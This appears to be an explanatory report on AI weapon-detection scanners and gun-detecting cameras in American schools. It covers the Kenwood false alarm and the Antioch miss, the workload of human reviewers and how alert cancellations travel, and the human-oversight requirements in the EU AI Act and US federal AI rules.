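Many schools that use Express want to keep it. For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman interviewed security directors and obtained emails and data from school districts. Some officials considered the FTC's case irrelevant to their own experience. An investment fund affiliated with the publisher owned Evolv shares at the time, so the choice of examples calls for some caution, but the schools' figures are still informative.

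The most detailed school figures come from Dorchester County, Maryland. Over seven months, Express flagged 33,515 of 145,460 scans, or 23%, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, including firearms. One flag in 272 was correct, compared with about one in 11 in the subway. Per scan, the county had about five times as many false alarms as the subway and found about a fifth as many weapons. Still, 123 weapons is a serious number, and the district might have found few of them without screening.

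Schools also credit the scanner with deterring students from bringing weapons. Weapon-related incidents at secondary schools in Alexandria, Virginia, fell by 71% during a pilot. In nearby Prince William County, the number of non-firearm weapons found fell by 72% in the first year, and Express found no firearms.

Deterrence doesn't require a perfect scanner. A student who thinks there is an even chance of being caught may well leave a knife at home. There is also a reason to take a fall in finds seriously, because

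weapons found = weapons carried × share found.

The same fall in the number of weapons found could occur whether students carry fewer weapons or just as many. Suppose students used to carry 100 weapons a year and staff found 25 of them, but in the year with scanners staff found seven, a fall of 72%. If the scanners raised the share found to 50%, students carried only 14 weapons that year, a fall of 86%, so deterrence was stronger than the fall in finds would indicate. But if staff stopped searching lockers and bags because they trusted a scanner that finds 7% of weapons, students still carried 100.

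A large percentage drop can also be due to chance when there are few incidents. A drop from seven incidents to two is also 71%, and one at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven if nothing had changed. Districts may also buy scanners after an unusually bad year, when incidents would probably fall even without them.

A district with many schools could test whether the scanners deter students from bringing weapons by introducing them at schools in random order. It would compare schools that have scanners with schools still waiting, using anonymous surveys about carrying weapons and counts of weapons found in other ways, such as through fights or tips. Neither measure depends on the scanner's hit rate. Some schools should get ordinary metal detectors instead, because the EFF puts the cost of Evolv Express at five times that of a metal detector, and the district needs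 to know whether the cheaper machine deters as many students.

The district would also need to test the scanner with real weapons at the setting it uses every day. The security director in Madera, California, had police officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied, though he acknowledged that small knives could get through at lower settings. Other schools would learn far more from published results by weapon, position on the body and sensitivity level than from his general impression. Even good results would not show that Express protects against a school shooting, since some attackers arrive with gun in hand and don't care whether an alarm sounds.

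### What a higher setting costs

The number of operators that a school needs for searches is roughly

students × alert rate × minutes per search / minutes in which students arrive.

Take a school where 1,000 students arrive over 30 minutes and a search takes half a minute. These two times are invented, but the alert rates are those Evolv published:

| Level | Searches, bags through Express | Operators | Searches, bags through X-ray | Operators |
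|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| E | 270 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| F | 430 | 8 | 60 | 1 |
| G | 600 | 10 | 160 | 3 |

The last two columns leave out the staff who run the X-ray belt and search flagged bags. Students also tend to arrive in bursts, so a real school would have to add staff or accept a queue.

If the school moves from setting D to E but has only two operators, the searches take about 68 minutes, and the last students get to class more than half an hour late. To keep up, the operators would have to cut each search to 13 seconds, and they may then miss the knife that the higher setting was supposed to find.

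Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease on Evolv scanners and another $250,000 a year for security staff, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Staff account for almost four-fifths of the annual cost. The FTC alleged that Evolv had promised to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Granite has students send their laptops along a conveyor to prevent false alarms, and a parent said the queue sometimes made her children late for class. In neighbouring Salt Lake City, the school board stopped paying for extra staff, and the one high school that kept the scanners runs them with its existing employees.

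Frequent false alarms also make operators less attentive, as they did with the airport screeners who dismissed correct alarms. At Dorchester County's rate, someone who checks 50 flags each morning would find a weapon about once every five or six school days, among about 270 laptops, binders and similar items. A correct alarm protects people only if the operator takes it as seriously as the first one of the day. In November 2024, Express flagged a student's gun at a school in Pittsburgh, and the school failed to confiscate it.

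## Gun-detecting cameras in American schools

Some American schools use software that searches the video from their ordinary security cameras for guns. The software can cover a whole corridor or car park, which a walk-through scanner can't, but unlike a scanner it can't find a gun in a pocket or a bag. Two events in 2025 drew attention to one such product, made by Omnilert. In January it did not detect the gun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. In October it flagged a student with a bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and police later handcuffed him at gunpoint.

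### From a video frame to a police call

Baltimore County's schools introduced Omnilert in 2023. The news site The Banner reports that it searches video from 9,500 cameras under a three-year contract worth $2.6 million. An alert passes through these steps:

1. The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them, and picks out anything that resembles a gun.
2. Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it.
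3. The alert goes to the school district's safety department and, at the same time, to the principal and some police officers.
4. The safety department validates or cancels the alert.
5. If it validates the alert, it asks the police to respond. If it cancels, nobody should take any further action.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), only the safety department may validate or cancel an alert. The messages also go to principals and other staff to keep them informed.

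Omnilert says its system sends human reviewers any image that could show a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. The company's own staff therefore have reason to forward doubtful images to the district, which is left to reject most of the false alarms.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. The times below come from the district's timeline, except 7:21, which comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four*.

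| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert arrives |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. The lawsuit alleges that they handcuffed and searched all four students.

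The safety department cancelled the alert at least 11 minutes before the principal's call. Her letter to families that week mentioned both but gave no times, so a reader could easily have thought that the cancellation came only after the police had searched the student.

### Which step failed

It isn't clear what caused the software's false alarm. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the case, concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. The cause matters because training the software on more pictures of shiny bags would do little to prevent false alarms caused by hands. Omnilert's staff, who were the first human check, forwarded the image. The second human check caught the error within about two minutes.

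The system then sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert, but the principal missed it at first. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message about the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and the police had cleared the school grounds.

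The students' lawyer describes the same call as an override. He asks in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for* whether the principal had the authority to send police after the cancellation. The district's procedure did not give her that authority. But if she hadn't seen the notice, she wasn't knowingly overruling anyone, and a stricter rule about overrides would not have stopped her. The inspector general's account of what she knew relies at least partly on her own statement. A record of when she opened each message would be better evidence.

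The police also had a chance to stop the response. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police department, and a police sergeant had helped cancel it. But the resource officer and the precinct acted on the principal's report. The responding officers went to a call about "a suspicious person with a weapon", which could describe either an eyewitness report or a rejected computer alert. The lawsuit alleges that they had the picture of Allen but didn't study it before drawing their guns.

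Poor training probably contributed. District officials told the inspector general that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the officials could not provide attendance records. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

Allen's grandfather suspects that race played a part, since Allen is Black. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software does not consider a person's race. But a detector with no information about race can still make more mistakes with dark skin or in certain lighting. Comparing false alarm rates for different groups on the same cameras would be a better test. Examining the software can't show whether the principal would have reported white students, which the grandfather also questioned.

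### What the company and the district changed

CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review* reports that Omnilert first said the system had "operated as designed". The superintendent agreed. Both were right about the steps up to the cancellation, but the district had also designed the system to send unreviewed alerts to people with no role in judging them. After the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

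The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It told administrators to take concerns to senior district staff, and the police department promised to remind resource officers of the evening procedure. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

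The app and a shorter list of recipients are likely to help more than reminders, because a principal who believes she is looking at a gun may not remember a training session months earlier. According to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), the district still uses Omnilert in all its schools. The students want a court to halt its use until training and procedures improve, but no court has yet ruled on their claims.

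### The gun that caused no alert in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School. He killed a 16-year-old girl, injured another student and then killed himself. Nashville's schools had adopted Omnilert in 2023 for $1 million, according to Nashville Scene.

The school district and Omnilert agree that the software did not detect the gun. A district spokesman said the shooter was too far away, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive, David Fraser, also blamed the shooter's position relative to the cameras, GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) reports. When a survivor sued Omnilert, the company attributed the failure to the district's choice of which cameras to connect, WPLN reports. Omnilert added that the same camera had raised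 an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting.

That later alert is good evidence that the camera and the software were running, but it doesn't show that the student's pistol was impossible to detect, since the officers may have stood closer or held their guns at a better angle. Omnilert has an interest in blaming the cameras' coverage. The district has less of one because it chose the cameras, so its agreement gives the explanation some weight. However, the district also had an expensive purchase to defend.

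"Too far away" could describe either of two failures, and the recording could show which one occurred. If the pistol never appears in the picture, the cause was a gap in coverage, as it was at the Gare de Lyon during the Olympics. If it appears but is only a few pixels wide, the software missed a gun in view, and the district needs closer cameras or better software.

Nashville has since connected more cameras to Omnilert and added a second gun detection system. Antioch also began a trial of Evolv's walk-through scanners, which can find some concealed guns cameras can't see.

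### Why reviewers could not have helped at Antioch

The software sent reviewers an image to reject at Kenwood, but it sent them nothing at Antioch, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised the alarm there. Like airport screeners who see only flagged bags, the reviewers could remove false alarms but could not catch guns the software had missed.

Having people watch all the video would be impractical. If one person could follow 20 screens, Baltimore County would need 475 people on duty to watch its 9,500 cameras. Schools therefore depend on students and staff to see the danger and call for help when the software misses a gun.

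Forbidding principals to contact the police in response to Kenwood would therefore be risky. A principal who sees a gun in a corridor must be able to call at once, whatever the software reports. The Kenwood principal had seen only the video behind an alert that three officials had already rejected, so her call added no evidence. A workable rule would let anyone report what they have seen or heard themselves, but require every question about an alert's image or video to go back to the reviewers.

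### What the alert figures reveal about accuracy

The district's software has produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police, according to the inspector general's report. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit presents this as a false positive rate above 99%. The share of alerts with no gun at all may be lower than that, because the software can correctly detect a gun that doesn't require a call to the police, such as a police officer's pistol. But some of the alerts that reviewers pass to the police turn out to be false, so the share that warned of real danger is probably well below 1%.

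The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives at 12 a day. If he is right, each camera produces one only about every 26 months, but the safety department still has to reject a dozen images every day.

None of these figures includes guns that the software missed. The official statements about Kenwood and Antioch cite no independent test of the hit rate. Baltimore County's schools and police showed a county councilman examples in which Omnilert had provided valuable information, but those examples don't show how often the software fails.

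A district could measure how reliably its system detects guns by having police officers carry replica guns past the cameras when students are away, with the software running and the reviewers informed. The tests should cover different distances, angles and lighting. Each room should have its own result, because the district's average could be high even if the cafeteria camera never detected a pistol at the far tables. In Nashville, an afternoon of such tests might have revealed the problem before the shooting.

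On 7 November 2025, after the false alarm at Kenwood, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Students had to move while officers searched and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), a partly AI-written report. If the safety department had validated that alert, the second human check failed, and better delivery of cancellations would not prevent that kind of failure.

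### Who should be able to cancel an alert

Central safety staff are a sensible choice to review alerts because they see alerts from every school and get regular practice at telling guns from umbrellas and phones. A principal may see few alerts but knows the building and can ask the football coach who is outside. The principal should therefore be able to give the reviewers information, but the reviewers should make the decision.

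Requiring two reviewers to agree before cancelling an alert can reduce the number of real guns they dismiss, but it also sends police on more needless trips. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reviewer wrongly cancels 5% of alerts for real guns and wrongly validates 2% of harmless alerts. At 12 harmless alerts a day, police would make a needless trip about once every four days. Two reviewers who make mistakes independently would wrongly cancel only 0.25% of alerts for real guns, but police would make a needless trip about once every two days. Two people who look at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should check the video or another camera.

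Another supplier, VOLT AI, proposes to have a person investigate each flagged event before alerting the school. Its founder told The Banner that he did not believe an incident like Kenwood would happen with his system. However, a person at Omnilert had also checked the Kenwood image and forwarded it. The founder said that a confirmed event may go straight to an emergency dispatch centre, so if VOLT AI's reviewer made the same mistake, police could be on their way before anyone at the school could cancel the alert.

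### How a cancellation should travel

A cancellation has to reach everyone who might act on the alert, including people who received it second-hand. At Kenwood, the principal allegedly sent the resource officer a screenshot, which he forwarded to the police. A later message from Omnilert could not update that screenshot. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking*, the inspector general warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

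A separate text message is a poor way to withdraw an alert, because the recipient may be looking at the original. The app could instead cover the image with the word "cancelled" and stop the video. It could also print a reference number on every image. A dispatcher who received a screenshot would then look up the number, or call the safety department, before sending officers. If officers were already on their way, the dispatcher would radio them and wait for each car to confirm. At Kenwood, the alert had been cancelled more than ten minutes before the principal called, so a check at any time from then until the officers arrived would have shown the cancellation.

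### Review time and response time

Checking an alert delays the response to a real gun. In a CNN report, Fraser said that Omnilert usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. The district's review at Kenwood took up to two minutes, and police reached the school six minutes after the principal's call. A two-minute review before the same call would have lengthened the response to eight minutes.

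The Antioch shooter fired ten rounds in about 17 seconds, according to *17 Seconds, 10 Shots, One Tweet*, published on a little-known website called Campus Alert Archive. If that is right, even a 20-second check that began with the first shot would have ended after the last one. An alert could have prevented those shots only if the software had detected the pistol well before he fired and someone had been able to act in time. In a longer attack, more people could die during a two-minute delay.

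Sending police without any review would save those minutes, but it would also send armed officers expecting a gunman to Baltimore County's schools 12 times a day on false alarms. At that rate, it is better to review alerts first, with a time limit in case no reviewer is available. For example, if no reviewer has responded within a minute, the system could pass the alert to the dispatcher, clearly marked as unreviewed, and the dispatcher could send officers while someone at the school checks the cameras. The officers would then know they were responding to an unconfirmed automated alert rather than a witness's report of a gun.

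## What European and US rules require of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own use of AI both require people to oversee certain systems, but neither specifies how many of the software's errors those people must be able to catch. The European duties apply only to high-risk systems, and by the European Commission's examples, most software for counting crowds or spotting weapons is not high-risk.

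### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the customer to take, or both, and these must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

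Clause (a) covers understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. Knowing the system's average error would not be enough. For example, an operator who knew only SAM3Count's average error on the Hajj videos would not expect its count to fall as the crowd grew.

Clause (b) concerns remaining aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system's output. It does not cover the other way operators misjudge alarms, which is trusting the software too little. The Swiss screeners did this when they dismissed about half of the correct alarms.

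Clause (c), on interpreting the output correctly, partly fills that gap. It could also affect how products display alarms, since few show the software's confidence level.

Clause (d) requires that the people overseeing the system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". In image on alarm only mode, screeners see only the bags the system flags, so they can reverse an alarm but not the absence of one. Read literally, the clause would rule out this mode. A provider could argue that "as appropriate and proportionate" allows a weaker safeguard, such as sending screeners a sample of unflagged bags.

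Under clause (e), the operator must be able to halt the system in a safe state. The crowd still needs monitoring after a crowd counter is switched off, so a safe state would require enough people in the control room to watch the video themselves. A count that is wrong but plausible also gives the operator no reason to stop the system.

The fifth paragraph requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It applies only to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition on street cameras, so it does not require a second person to confirm an alert about a gun. EU or national law can exempt the police from this check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

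### What Article 26 adds for users

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force or a transport company. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A single officer who gets two alarms a minute, as in Cannes, arguably lacks that support.

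A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For camera software, this could plausibly cover camera height and lighting.

If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use. It must also report serious incidents immediately, although police forces don't have to disclose sensitive operational data. These duties depend on someone noticing the problem. A detector keeps no record of the weapons it misses, so a deployer that doesn't check for misses may never have a reason to suspend it.

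The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. This duty doesn't cover video, so if a company keeps its recordings for only 24 hours, as the Paris transport operator RATP did, an auditor can later count the alerts but can't look for events the system missed.

### Which screening systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses by field, including biometrics and law enforcement. The Commission explains both with examples, in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and the European Commission's *Biometrics*:

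| Purpose of the system | High-risk in these examples? |
|---|---|
| Detect weapons or suspicious parcels | No |
| Predict overcrowding or stampedes | Not as an assessment of who may become a victim of crime |
| Count people, or detect them on railway tracks, with thermal cameras | No |
| Detect running, raised arms or a fighting stance | No |
| Judge whether a concert audience is becoming aggressive | Yes |
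| Sort airport passengers by inferred ethnic origin | Yes |

Most of what the French camera experiment looked for resembles the first four rows, but France's own law still required people to stay in control of the software.

The examples cover software that identifies people or assesses something about them as individuals, such as their emotions or their likelihood of offending. They don't cover gun detectors, which assess objects. This is a narrow view of the risk, because a false gun alarm also singles out a person. At Kenwood High School, police pointed guns at a student after software misread an image of him.

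Similar systems can be classified differently. A camera that detects a "fighting stance" is outside Annex III, but a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" to predict whether someone will fight is inside, because it infers anger. Suppliers can therefore influence a product's classification by how they describe its purpose. Adding facial recognition to a weapon detector could also make it high-risk. The examples are guidance, and courts could interpret the Act differently.

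### How the Act treats airport equipment

According to *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act, an AI system is also high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, and that product must need an independent conformity assessment. The Act applies in full to products under Section A of Annex I but only indirectly to those under Section B, which includes the regulation on civil aviation security.

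The EU AI Act applies to airport security equipment indirectly, through Article 102. This article amends the aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on approving and using security equipment that contains AI (European Commission's *Article 102*). A recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* adds that this must not interfere with the sector's existing assessment and enforcement.

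Article 14 therefore doesn't directly set an airport's duties. The Commission must take it "into account" when writing new aviation rules, but that wording leaves the Commission free to adapt the requirements. Article 102 doesn't reopen the 2023 rule that allowed software to clear some cabin bags without a screener. It also refers only to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Article 14. Article 26 is in Section 3, so the deployer's duties to provide competent overseers and to suspend a risky system don't carry over.

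### Application dates after the 2026 changes

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Duties for products under Section A of Annex I start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which also mentions a grace period for some older systems. Article 102 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 102*, so the Commission must already consider the oversight requirements for airport equipment. Article 14 starts to bind providers of facial recognition systems more than a year after that date.

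### The US rules on high-impact AI

The US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget dated 3 April 2025. They bind federal agencies such as the TSA but not school districts or city police, so they would not have applied to the scanners in Utica or the cameras in Baltimore County.

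The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, including weapon detection in law enforcement. The European examples do not include weapon detection. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. It is debatable whether a TSA checkpoint is a law enforcement setting, but the general definition also covers public safety.

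The memorandum allows a high-impact rating whether or not a person oversees the decision. The Department of Homeland Security had earlier rated some uses as not affecting rights because a person reviewed the output, and Just Security objected that people tend to defer to automated outputs. Under the "principal basis" wording, an agency could still argue that the officer, not the software, makes the decision. That argument is plausible for a flagged bag that a screener inspects, but it fails for an unflagged bag that no screener sees, because the software's output is then the only basis for clearing it of prohibited items.

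Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor keeps the software secret, the agency can submit its own test data and examine the output. The agency must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not work on the system, and have a named official sign to accept the risk.

Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for unforeseen problems, including changes in the software or its surroundings. It must periodically train and assess operators on that specific system, and provide suitable human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also collect feedback and, where appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

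Agencies are excused from these practices in two main cases. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must reconfirm the waiver each year. Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. Otherwise, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. In July 2026, journalists and policy analysts were still judging agencies by these rules.

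### Homeland Security's inventory

Each agency must publish a yearly list of its AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 list rated 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that many entries lacked information on safeguards until an update in July, more than three months after the deadline.

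The update reclassified only one system as high-impact, the TSA's Answer Engine, a chatbot that checkpoint staff use to look up procedures on a mobile device. It does not detect or count anything. The TSA started using it on 11 June and reported its risk management practices, but said an appeal process was not applicable. A policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology disagreed, arguing that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or refused travel.

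The Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD detects people in distress in the water. Its task is closer to baggage screening because both involve searching images for rare targets. The department rated the system high-impact and had listed it as a pilot, a status that can exempt a system from the minimum practices. The update showed that the system had become operational in September 2024 and that the department had since retired it.

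Under the previous administration's rules, DHS classed software that identifies suspected contraband in suitcases as safety-impacting, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), which the United States presented to a regional meeting of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes the TSA's current version of this technology, an algorithm that finds prohibited items in carry-on bags so that officers can "focus on alarmed bags".

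The reported safeguards are general. The TSA and a government laboratory are developing tests, partly with artificial images, of whether such algorithms respond to the threat itself and not to irrelevant details. The TSA also keeps people in charge of "complex or ambiguous situations". But when the algorithm misses a knife, the bag causes no alarm, so the situation doesn't look complex or ambiguous to the officer. The paper doesn't give the algorithm's rating in the inventory, its hit rate or how many of its errors officers catch.

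Customs and Border Protection deleted information it had previously reported about an identity-checking app's safeguards, and downgraded the app from high-impact without giving a reason in the inventory. The memorandum requires agencies to publish a justification for such decisions, as far as law and policy allow.

### Does a duty to have a person in charge require evidence?

The European wording gives a regulator some grounds for demanding evidence that overseers notice errors, since oversight could hardly be effective if they never did, and clause (a) mentions detecting anomalies. But Article 14 requires the provider only to enable people to detect them, not to measure whether they succeed. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but does not require them to be tested. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations often present an organisational chart as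 proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person would recognise a bomb that the software had missed.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act treats accuracy and oversight as separate requirements. A provider could therefore test the software alone and never test it with its operators, though the two results can differ widely. In the Swiss experiment with electronic devices, screeners could override the software, and together they found far fewer bombs than the software had marked on its own.

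The American memorandum comes closer to requiring evidence because it calls for "assessment" of operators. But it sets no method or minimum score, so an agency could arguably comply by giving them a written quiz about the product.

European aviation rules contain the clearest requirement to measure screeners' performance. They set a minimum hit rate for screeners on inserted threat images, though this rate covers only the images that screeners see. The rules also limit how long screeners can look at images. Compliance with that limit is easy to check but doesn't show that screeners find threats.

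### General duties or measured standards

Supporters of general duties can point out that one law has to cover systems as different as facial recognition and medical software, and no single hit rate would suit them all. A published pass mark could also help attackers, and staff may learn to recognise the tests, as they did at some US airports. General duties also cover failures that a detection test would miss. At Kenwood, the school district's reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but this did not stop the principal or the police.

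Measured standards are easier to enforce because a regulator can compare a result with a requirement. They also make it harder to stop worrying about the software just because there is a human reviewer. A specialist criticises this habit in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

A standard based on measured performance needs enough tests to be fair. Suppose a rule required operators to find at least half of the targets that the software misses, and testers planted 20 such targets. An operator would have to find 15 of them to show with 95% confidence that their long-run rate was above half. Someone who finds 70% in the long run would fail that test more than half the time. With 100 targets, the pass mark would be 59, and the same person would almost always pass.

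Most venues could not run 100 such tests for each operator, but they could pool results across a team. This would show whether the arrangement works, without judging individuals on too little data. A law could therefore keep the general duties and also require deployers to test operators and software together, using planted targets that include some the software fails to flag. Deployers would report the results and their margin of error confidentially to the regulator, and repeat the tests after major updates. The regulator could then set minimum hit rates for uses with enough data, such as airport baggage, and wait to set them for newer uses, such as crowd counting.
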